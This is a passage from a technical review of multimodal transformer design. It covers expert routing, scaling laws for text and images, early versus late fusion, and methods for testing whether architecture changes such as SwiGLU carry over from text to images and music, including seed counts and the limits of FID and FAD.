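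They also separated the parts one at a time in a model with 880 million parameters. Separate feed-forward layers brought the largest gain. Separating the queries, keys and values then saved a further third of the compute for images and a tenth for text. Separate normalization made almost no difference once the other parts were separate.

### Beyond Language Modeling

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) at Meta and New York University compared the main designs at equal compute in *Beyond Language Modeling*. They trained their transformers from scratch on Transfusion's two tasks. Text tokens attend only to earlier tokens, while the tokens within an image all attend to one another.

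The transformers started from random weights, but most of them did not learn images from raw pixels. In the main experiments, SigLIP 2, an encoder already trained on images and text, turned each image into 256 vectors. Its weights stayed frozen.

The table shows the results as Tong and colleagues added changes one at a time. DPG measures how well a generated image follows a detailed description.

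| Design | Text perplexity (lower is better) | DPG (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feed-forward layers, older image encoder | 15.93 | 0.45 |
| Separate feed-forward layers | 15.13 | 0.47 |
| The same, with SigLIP 2 | 15.06 | 0.57 |
| Mixture of experts, with SigLIP 2 | 12.49 | 0.63 |

Separating the feed-forward layers lowered the text loss by 0.052 nats, slightly more than SwiGLU's 0.041 in Shazeer's experiment. The better image encoder hardly affected text but greatly improved the images. The mixture of experts then lowered the text loss by another 0.187 nats and beat Mixture-of-Transformers on both measures.

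The designs being compared use equal compute but differ in total parameters. Each uses about 1.5 billion parameters per token, but the model with separate feed-forward layers has 2.3 billion in total, while the paper's standard mixture-of-experts model has about 13.5 billion. The extra parameters take up memory and probably account for part of the gain. When Tong and colleagues increased the number of experts from 32 to 1,008 without changing the compute per token, results on both text and images kept improving.

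The 32-expert version has 2.3 billion parameters in total, the same as the model with separate feed-forward layers. Comparing the two would help show whether a learned router assigns tokens better than a fixed rule does. The experiment on the number of experts instead used a fully shared model with 1.5 billion parameters as its baseline.

The size of the experts also mattered. Tong and colleagues went from 16 large experts, with one active per token, to 256 smaller ones, with 16 active, while keeping the compute the same. Results improved for both text and images, but images stopped benefiting from smaller experts earlier than text did.

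They also tried reserving one always-active expert for text and another for images, and recommend this because it gave the best results. But text perplexity improved only from 14.802 to 14.785, a drop in loss of about 0.001 nats. Repeated runs of Shazeer's text model varied by at least 0.005 nats, so this difference could easily be noise.

### The gain from experts was smaller in the mixed model

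Mixtures of experts were already common in language models, so the study can also show how well their benefit carries over from text. Tong and colleagues trained text-only, image-only and mixed models, each with and without experts. The table gives the results at $10^{21}$ operations.

| Model and measure | Without experts | With experts |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, perplexity | 13.6 | 12.0 |
| Text and images, perplexity | 13.3 | 12.3 |
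| Images only, FID | 41.5 | 39.8 |
| Text and images, FID | 39.3 | 39.2 |

Lower is better for both text loss and FID. Using experts reduced the text loss by 0.125 nats in the text-only model and by 0.078 in the mixed one. It improved FID by 1.7 in the image-only model but by only 0.1 in the mixed one. At this budget, the mixed model kept part of the benefit to text but almost none of the benefit to image quality.

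One likely reason is that the mixed model without experts already had some of the same benefit, because it used separate feed-forward layers, the default in this study. Text and images also have to share the experts in the mixed model. Each figure comes from a single model, so the noise is unknown, but the pattern is a reason not to add up gains from separate experiments.

### A fixed rule or a learned router?

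In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) also found that learned routing works better than fixed routing by data type. They trained 457 models that read text and images but write only text. A mixture of eight experts, with one active for each token, clearly beat a model with one feed-forward layer for text and another for images, though here too the mixture had more parameters in total.

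Liang and colleagues found the opposite when they compared their own design, Mixture-of-Transformers, with a mixture of four experts. They included the mixture to check that their gains didn't come just from having more parameters. It had more parameters than their design but did worse on images and speech. With 7 billion active parameters, it no longer improved image training over the shared model.

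Extra parameters therefore can't fully explain why learned routing succeeds elsewhere. The type of routing may matter more. In the mixture that Liang and colleagues tested, each expert picks the tokens it scores highest, whereas in most language models each token picks its experts. An expert that picks from the whole sequence can use information about later tokens, which a model doesn't have when it generates text. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the mixture look better than it is, and that the routing may also transfer badly to data unlike the training set.

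The mixture also had only four experts, and Tong and colleagues found that a few large experts work less well than many small ones. A fairer test would compare Mixture-of-Transformers against a mixture of many small experts with the same total number of parameters, but none of these three studies includes such a test.

Routers learn to separate text from images to some extent even without being instructed to. Tong and colleagues counted an expert as a text expert if the router sent text tokens to it more than three times as often as image tokens. There were far more text experts than image experts, especially in the early layers. In the mixture that Shukor and colleagues trained, experts specialized most in the first and last layers, and text and images shared experts more in the middle layers. Both patterns suggest that the best amount of sharing varies with depth, which a rule that treats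 every layer alike can't capture.

Researchers also disagree about whether text and images should share attention. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from Meta and Oxford, recommends separate feed-forward layers but shared attention and normalization, because sharing attention helps text and images benefit from each other. Liang and colleagues got better results when they separated attention too. However, they used Chameleon's training task, while the newer study used Transfusion's, and Liang and colleagues' results show that the task can change how much text gains from separation.

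### Competition between text and images

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, had earlier tried to predict when two kinds of data would help or hinder each other. Henighan and colleagues had fitted scaling laws to models of text and images in 2020, but without a term for this interaction. For datasets $D_i$ and $D_j$ of equal size, the new formula was

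$$L=\frac{L_i+L_j}{2}-C_{ij}+\frac{A_{ij}}{N^{\alpha_{ij}}}+\frac{B_{ij}}{(|D_i|+|D_j|)^{\beta_{ij}}}$$

$L_i$ and $L_j$ are the losses of separate models of the same size, and $C_{ij}$ is the most that training on both could lower the average loss. The last two terms are the loss added by sharing one model, and they shrink as the model and the data grow. If $C_{ij}$ is 0.10 and the last two terms total 0.15, the joint model's average loss is 0.05 higher than that of the separate models. If growth reduces that total to 0.06, the joint model's average loss is 0.04 lower.

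Aghajanyan and colleagues fitted the formula to pairs of data types using models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. For speech and text, it predicted that a combined model could match separate speech and text models with the least compute if it had 28 billion parameters and was trained on 45 billion tokens. They then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and reported that it did better than the separate models. The prediction succeeded well beyond the fitted sizes, but only for speech and text, not for text and images.

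They also linked competition between kinds of data to unstable training. Sudden jumps in the gradient were more frequent when the model was larger and when the fitted $\alpha_{ij}$ was lower. A lower $\alpha_{ij}$ means that the harm from sharing a model shrinks more slowly as the model grows. Sometimes the loss stopped improving on one kind of data while it continued to improve on the other. In one run with 2.7 billion parameters, the loss on speech stayed flat for about 15,000 steps. This fits with Chameleon's trouble, although a correlation doesn't show that competition caused the jumps.

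Tong and colleagues found little competition between text and other data in much smaller models. They trained one model on 520 billion text tokens and others on the same text plus about as many tokens of other data. Adding video left perplexity on web text unchanged or slightly better, while adding images with captions from the web worsened it. They therefore attribute the decline to the captions, which differ from ordinary web text, rather than to the images. On a second text collection less like the training data, every mixture did slightly worse than the text-only model.

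The mixed models trained on about twice as many tokens as the text-only model. The experiment shows that adding video and images to a fixed amount of text does little harm, but with the same total compute, the text-only model could have trained on twice as much text.

*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much compute a mixture-of-experts model that learned directly from image patches needed to reach a given text loss. The first row below gives the compute used on text, and the second gives the compute used on all the data, both relative to a text-only model.

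| | 10 image-text tokens per 100 text tokens | 20 per 100 | 30 per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spent on text | 0.952 | 0.915 | 0.899 |
| Total compute | 1.047 | 1.098 | 1.169 |

The mixed models needed slightly less compute on text, so the image data helped a little, but they needed 5% to 17% more compute overall. Whether text and images compete therefore depends on what one holds fixed. These results point to mutual benefit by the definition that Aghajanyan and colleagues used, which compares models trained on the same amount of each kind of data. But a developer with a fixed compute budget who cares only about text would do better to train on text alone. The estimates assume that the text loss falls towards the same limit at the same rate whatever the mixture.

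Text can also help a model with images more than images help it with text. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, adding text improved image understanding and generation. Adding image-understanding data improved image generation but slightly harmed language, and adding image-generation data had little effect on image understanding or language. However, the researchers kept the image data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text, so the models with the most text also trained for five times as long. They also used the same random seed in every experiment, so the results don't show how much scores vary by chance.

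*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) uses a formula with two coefficients for each pair of data types, one for each direction, so it can represent text helping images more than images help text. A single interaction term for each pair couldn't represent that difference. The formula also accounts for unequal amounts of data and for repeated examples. The paper fits it to mixture-of-experts models trained on text, images and audio, with 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters.

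### How fast should each kind of data grow?

In the models without experts, Tong and colleagues found that the best amount of data grows with compute as $C^{0.53}$ for language and $C^{0.63}$ for vision. The best model size grows as $C^{0.47}$ for language and $C^{0.37}$ for vision. A single model has only one size, so the useful question is how much data of each kind that size calls for. Combining the two laws for each kind of data gives

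$$D_{\text{language}}\propto N^{0.53/0.47}\approx N^{1.13},\qquad D_{\text{vision}}\propto N^{0.63/0.37}\approx N^{1.70}$$

Dividing one by the other, the ratio of vision data to language data grows as $N^{0.57}$. Going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters multiplies $N$ by 100, and

$$100^{0.57}\approx 14$$

The ratio of image tokens to text tokens that a model needs would be 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters as at 1 billion. At a trillion parameters it would be about 51 times as high as at 1 billion, so a developer would have to train the model too little on images or too much on text.

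With experts, the data exponents were 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision. The same calculation gives about a 5-fold increase, measured in active parameters. The gap narrows because experts raise the language exponent much more than the vision exponent.

The 14-fold estimate is uncertain because it depends heavily on the vision exponent. It would fall to about 3-fold if that exponent were 0.58 instead of 0.63, and tuning alone changed Yin and colleagues' video exponent by 0.11. The longest extrapolation also goes far beyond the sizes anyone tested.

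The exponent also describes learning from visual features that SigLIP 2 had already learned to extract, rather than from raw images. The law leaves out the data and compute used to train SigLIP 2. In Yan and colleagues' experiments with raw 32×32 images, the data exponent was only about 0.45.

The table compares data exponents from several studies. The exponents for Aghajanyan and colleagues come from applying the formula $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ to their fits for separate text and image models.

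| Study | Model | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghajanyan and colleagues | No experts, predicts image codes | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Shukor and colleagues | No experts, writes only text | 0.48 | 0.48 (captions) |
| Tong and colleagues | No experts, removes noise from images | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues | Experts, removes noise from images | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Wu and colleagues | Experts, reads image patches | 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.38 |

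Shukor and colleagues found no gap between text and captions. But their models never generate images, so the caption figure measures how well they learn to write about pictures. Generating pictures is a different task and may well require more data.

They also found, like Tong and colleagues, that experts shift the balance towards data. Averaged over all their data, the exponent rose from 0.47 without experts to 0.66 with them. This is one of the better-supported results in this area, because two studies with different training tasks agree on the direction of the shift.

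Wu and colleagues also used experts, but their exponents don't fit this pattern and imply that the model should grow much faster than the data. This may be because they read the losses for smaller budgets from partway through longer training runs, the shortcut that Yan and colleagues blame for the early scaling laws. Their model-size exponent for text, about 0.65, is also close to those early estimates. If the learning rate was still falling when they took these readings, the true data exponents are probably higher.

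### Early and late fusion in current models

Models also differ in where they first combine text and images. In late fusion, a separate encoder processes the image before passing its output to the language model. In early fusion, image patches or codes enter the main transformer almost directly.

Shukor and colleagues trained early-fusion and late-fusion models from scratch. Loss fell with compute at almost the same rate in both, with exponents of 0.0492 for early fusion and 0.0494 for late fusion. Early fusion was slightly better in small models, used less memory and trained faster. After further training on questions about images, models with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6% accuracy with early fusion and 46.8% with late fusion. Adding experts to the early-fusion model raised its average to 48.2%.

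These results are compatible with the large improvement that Tong and colleagues got from SigLIP 2, because that encoder was already trained, whereas the encoders in the comparison by Shukor and colleagues started from scratch. Late fusion may be popular largely because it lets developers reuse trained parts. Starting from a trained language model gives a similar head start. A model trained from scratch needed fewer than 100 billion tokens to catch up on captions, but might need up to a trillion for text and for documents that mix text with images.

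Published descriptions of current flagship models sometimes conflict on whether a model uses early or late fusion. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* lists Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 and Gemini as early-fusion models, and Llama 3 and Qwen3-VL as late-fusion models. But Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper from the Kimi team, probably about the same K2.5 model, as an example of late fusion. The disagreement may be partly about what "late fusion" means, since a model can have a pretrained image encoder, as late fusion does, and still train on text and images together from early on.

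## What experiment would confirm that a finding from text holds elsewhere?

To test whether a change such as SwiGLU or RMSNorm carries over from text, researchers would need to train the same model with and without it, both on text and in the new domain, under conditions that make the two gains comparable. Researchers who add such a change to an image or music model usually want a better model, so they rarely train the version without it.

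### What the re-tests on text recommend

Narang and colleagues ended their re-test with four recommendations:

- Try a change in several unrelated codebases.
- Apply it to a wide range of tasks, possibly including computer vision.
- Keep the training settings fixed as far as possible, or measure how sensitive the change is to them.
- Report the mean and standard deviation of repeated runs instead of the best run.

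Zhao and colleagues added three more:

- Train the baseline with several seeds to establish a noise floor.
- Test changes to attention on practical tasks as well as on loss.
- Check that a change still trains stably in a larger model with the same settings.

All seven apply outside text, but they don't cover two problems that are worse there. The first is that researchers who work on images and sound often change the tokenizer or the training task along with the architecture, and either can matter more than the architecture. The baseline and the variant therefore have to use the same tokenizer and training task. The second problem is selective reporting. Someone who tries a change on six kinds of data has to publish all six results, including the runs that failed.

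*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing a ready-made protocol. Contributors compare a change with a baseline at five compute budgets, from $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations. They then train billion-parameter models on about 160 billion tokens and test them on practical tasks. Both versions use the same data and tokenizer, and contributors record their failed trials. The protocol covers only text, so a researcher would first have to build an equivalent series of baselines for images or music.

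### The test step by step

Suppose the question is whether SwiGLU helps as much on written piano music as on text.

1. Before training anything, choose the domains, the measures and the smallest gain worth having, and publish the list.
2. In each domain, build the best baseline available and a variant that differs only in the feed-forward layer. Match their parameters and compute, which for SwiGLU means a narrower layer. If another part may interfere, as LayerScale did with SwiGLU in ViT-5, run the comparison with and without that part.
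3. Use the same training task in both domains, here next-token prediction. Otherwise a different result on music could come from the task.
4. Search for good training settings separately for the baseline and the variant, with the same ranges and the same number of trials.
5. Retrain the best version of each with new seeds, changing both the initial weights and the order of the data. The best of many trials is partly lucky, so its original score shouldn't count.
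6. Repeat all this at three or more model sizes. Fit the trend to the smaller sizes and use it to predict the largest.
7. Compare only finished runs. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that two methods can swap places as the learning rate falls towards the end of training.
8. Convert the gains into compute, and check them against a measure of practical use.

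### Do shared settings penalize new designs?

A change to the transformer may fail a re-test because the settings were wrong for it. Engineers have spent years finding settings that suit the standard transformer. If a comparison uses those settings for both models, the standard transformer performs at its best, while the variant may fall far short of its own best. Wen and colleagues tested this for optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights. The Lion optimizer worked best with a weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero) of about 0.6, while the standard optimizer, AdamW, worked best at about 0.1. Giving both the same value would handicap at least one of them.

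Narang and colleagues mainly answer that a useful change should not need special settings, which is a sensible standard for a drop-in part. They add that if the settings were the problem, a few of the many changes they tested should have suited those settings by chance. That argument is weaker, because settings tuned for the baseline can put every change at a disadvantage.

Zhao and colleagues say that tuning each change would reintroduce the confound they wanted to remove. That is a real risk when only the new design is tuned. Wen and colleagues found that adjusting just the learning rate in a widely copied recipe doubled the training speed of a 100-million-parameter model. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, although some earlier papers had claimed speedups of two times or more. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup was only about 1.1 times.

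Tuning the baseline can also matter more than changing the architecture. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested Canon layers, which add to each token's vector a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it. Canon layers raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on 13 benchmarks by 0.8 points. Without them, the tuned baseline already scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's model on a similar set of ten benchmarks, with the same data and budget.

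The best response to the objection is to report results both with shared settings and after an equal search over settings for each design. The first result shows whether a change works without retuning, and the second shows whether it can help at all. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a guide to optimizers, lists what such a report should contain, including every value tried, the number of trials for each method and the rule for choosing the winner.

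Researchers can sometimes go further and try more settings for the losing design than for the winning one. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared pre-norm with the original post-norm, which normalizes after the residual addition. At two of the three model sizes, the researchers tried four times as many settings for post-norm, and pre-norm still did better. Poor tuning is therefore unlikely to explain post-norm's worse results.

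### Small models need the most tuning

Lourie and colleagues found that good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random trials therefore have a 28% chance of including at least one such setting for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. The team could fit a reliable scaling law to their small models with 256 settings per size, but not with 16. Since small models take little compute to train, researchers can do most of the search on them.

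Their comparison of pre-norm and post-norm also shows the danger of extrapolating. They fitted scaling laws at 4 million and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. Pre-norm scaled better over that range. The fitted curves imply that post-norm overtakes it at very large sizes if each design has its own irreducible loss, but that pre-norm stays ahead if both share the same one. The result is therefore only reliable near the sizes they tested.

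### Converting a gain into compute

Researchers have to convert gains on text and music into compute before comparing them, because a nat per token of text is not equivalent to a nat per token of music. If the baseline's reducible loss falls as $C^{-\alpha}$ and a variant multiplies that loss by $r$, the compute-equivalent gain is $r^{-1/\alpha}$. The table shows this gain for a 2% cut in reducible loss ($r=0.98$). The second exponent comes from Gundlach and colleagues, and the others come from Henighan and colleagues.

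| Data and type of loss | $\alpha$ | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Text, whole loss | 0.048 | 1.52 |
| Text, reducible loss | 0.093 | 1.24 |
| 32×32 images, reducible loss | 0.10 | 1.22 |
| 8×8 images, reducible loss | 0.19 | 1.11 |

The text fit in the first row has no irreducible term, so its 2% is a cut in the whole loss. This makes a 2% cut seem worth far more on text than on 32×32 images. Gundlach and colleagues put the irreducible loss of their text at 1.9 nats. For a model with a total loss of 3.8 nats, a 2% cut in the whole loss is therefore a 4% cut in the reducible loss, which is worth a factor of 1.55 with their exponent. The two text fits nearly agree when a 2% cut in the first is compared with a 4% cut in the second.

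Absolute differences in loss are even less comparable. For the same text model, a drop of 0.01 nats per token is equivalent to about 6% more compute. A billion-parameter model of 32×32 images has only about 0.116 nats of reducible loss left, so the same drop is equivalent to about 2.5 times the compute.

The image figure, however, is sensitive to the estimate of the irreducible loss. Henighan and colleagues' two fits for those images give 2.20 and 2.21, a difference as large as the gain. It is safer to use a method that doesn't need this estimate, which is to train the baseline at several compute budgets, so that its losses fall on either side of the variant's, and read off the compute at which the two losses match.

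### How many runs?

None of these studies works out how many runs a test of transfer needs, but the standard formula for comparing two averages gives an estimate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, when repeated runs have a standard deviation $\sigma$, each version needs about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. With Zhao and colleagues' standard deviation of 0.0021 on benchmark accuracy and a gain of 0.005, this gives 2.8, or three runs each of the baseline and the variant.

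Showing that the gain differs between two domains takes more runs, because it compares four groups, a baseline and a variant in each domain, and all four add noise. The 2 in the formula becomes a 4, so detecting a difference of 0.005 between the gains takes about six runs in each group, or 24 in all. This assumes that both domains have the same noise level and the same units.

These numbers are minimums, because the formula treats the standard deviation as known. If researchers estimate it from the same three runs per version, their chance of detecting the gain falls to about 60%, and they need a fourth run per version to get back to 80%. The standard deviation of 0.0021 also comes from only three runs. If the true value were twice as large, every group would need four times as many runs.

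Converting loss to compute magnifies noise. If the reducible loss varies by 0.5% between seeds and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the compute-equivalent gain varies by about 5%. Distinguishing a gain of 1.2 on text from one of 1.1 on music would then take about 11 runs in each group.

Measuring one run repeatedly does not replace training with more seeds. In *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), a new design led its rival at 30 checkpoints in a row. Runs with more seeds showed that the first seed had been unusually good for the new design and unusually bad for its rival, and the paper attributes the lead to the seed.

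The full test is still practical at small sizes. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. Suppose a researcher tests SwiGLU on text and music at those three small sizes, trying 128 settings per group at the two smaller sizes and 32 at the largest, then doing six final runs per group at each size. The whole test would take about as much compute as three runs with a billion parameters. Image diffusion models would take far more, because they seem to need about ten times as many tokens per parameter as text models.

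### "No gain found" and "shown to be equal"

A test that finds no gain may be too small to detect one. Suppose SwiGLU improves accuracy on music by an average of 0.002, with three runs of each version and a standard deviation of 0.0021. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.0017 to 0.0057. This includes zero, so the test has not shown a gain, but it also includes 0.005, so a useful gain is still possible.

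To show that two designs are practically equal, researchers choose the largest difference they would ignore, then check that the whole 90% interval lies within that margin. With 12 runs of each version and the same averages, the interval would be 0.0005 to 0.0035. If the margin were 0.005, SwiGLU's gain on music would be real but too small to matter.

A similar mistake is easy to make when comparing domains. If SwiGLU gained 0.006 on text and 0.004 on music, again with three runs each, only the text gain would be statistically significant. That wouldn't show that the gain failed to carry over to music, because the two gains differ by only 0.002, less than the standard error of that difference (0.0024).

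Architectures that perform equally well on one test may also differ on another. Allen-Zhu reports that when researchers carefully tuned language models with 1.3 billion parameters and trained them on 100 billion tokens, most differences between architectures disappeared on standard benchmarks. With one to two trillion tokens, every transformer with Canon layers had a higher benchmark average than every comparable transformer without them. Even then, models that replace attention with a fixed-size state matched or beat transformers on the standard benchmarks, but were worse at recalling a birth year from a text with 500 unrelated tokens mixed in. A test of transfer therefore needs at least one task that depends on the part under test, such as processing larger images to test a position encoding.

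### Measuring success in images and music

For GPT-style models, the best first measure is loss on held-out data. It takes little compute, and differences between seeds are easy to measure. But losses are only comparable if both versions use the same tokenizer, and researchers disagree about how reliably loss reflects a model's abilities. Lourie and colleagues argue that models trained on the same data with equal loss have equal abilities, and their pre-norm and post-norm models fit that pattern. Zhao and colleagues' results with sigmoid attention contradict it, unless a fault in the implementation caused them. If the experiment also measures how well the models work in practical use, it doesn't have to settle this disagreement.

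For generated images, the usual measure is FID. A recognition network called Inception turns real and generated images into vectors of features. FID then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the two sets, with tr standing for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries:

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{gen}}\|^2+\text{tr}\,\Sigma_{\text{real}}+\text{tr}\,\Sigma_{\text{gen}}-2\,\text{tr}\sqrt{\Sigma_{\text{real}}\,\Sigma_{\text{gen}}}$$

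FID compares only the mean and covariance of image features. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, adjusted 512 images of random noise until the mean and covariance of their features nearly matched those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7 (lower is better), compared with 58.6 for real photographs held out from the reference set.

FID also doesn't distinguish too little variety from too much. With a single feature, equal means and a standard deviation of 1 for the real images, it reduces to $(1-s)^2$, where $s$ is the standard deviation for the generated images. Generators with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 therefore both score 0.25. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) gives a practical case where FID ranks an older generator, BigGAN, above one whose images look more varied.

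FID also depends on the number of images. When Chen compared two sets of real images, FID was 24.3 with 2,000 images in each and 1.99 with 25,000. Lee and Pak (2026) argue in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* that the choice of reference images affects scores too. According to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), even the method of shrinking the images and the software version can change the result. Both versions of a model therefore need to be scored with the same number of images, reference set and code.

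These precautions don't make FID match human judgment. FID compares images using features from Inception, a network trained to recognize the categories in ImageNet. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites evidence that FID underrates diffusion models on faces. In *One-Step Offline Distillation of Diffusion-based Models via Koopman Modeling* (2025), 30 people compared faces from two generators and could hardly tell which were more realistic, despite a gap in FID. A modest improvement in FID from a new architecture is therefore weak evidence unless it recurs across seeds and people can see it.

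The audio version, FAD, depends heavily on the network that supplies the features. *MuQ-Eval* (2026) cites a rank correlation of 0.14 between FAD and listeners' preferences when that network is VGGish, which *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) says MusicGen's developers used. If there are no ties, this means FAD puts 57% of pairs in the same order as listeners do, while chance would give 50%. A newer measure, MAD, reaches 0.62, or 81% of pairs. Researchers agree less on what to measure for written music, and *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation* (2025) notes that many papers define their own metrics.

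Listening tests are still the main check on musical quality, but *Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics* (2026) finds that the number of listeners, the rating scales and the qualities rated vary widely between papers. Asking listeners to choose between two clips avoids differences in how people use a scale. A test needs about 30 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that people prefer one design 75% of the time, and about 190 if they prefer it 60% of the time. The clips should also come from several training runs of each design, because with only one run each, listeners' preferences may reflect chance differences in training rather than the designs.
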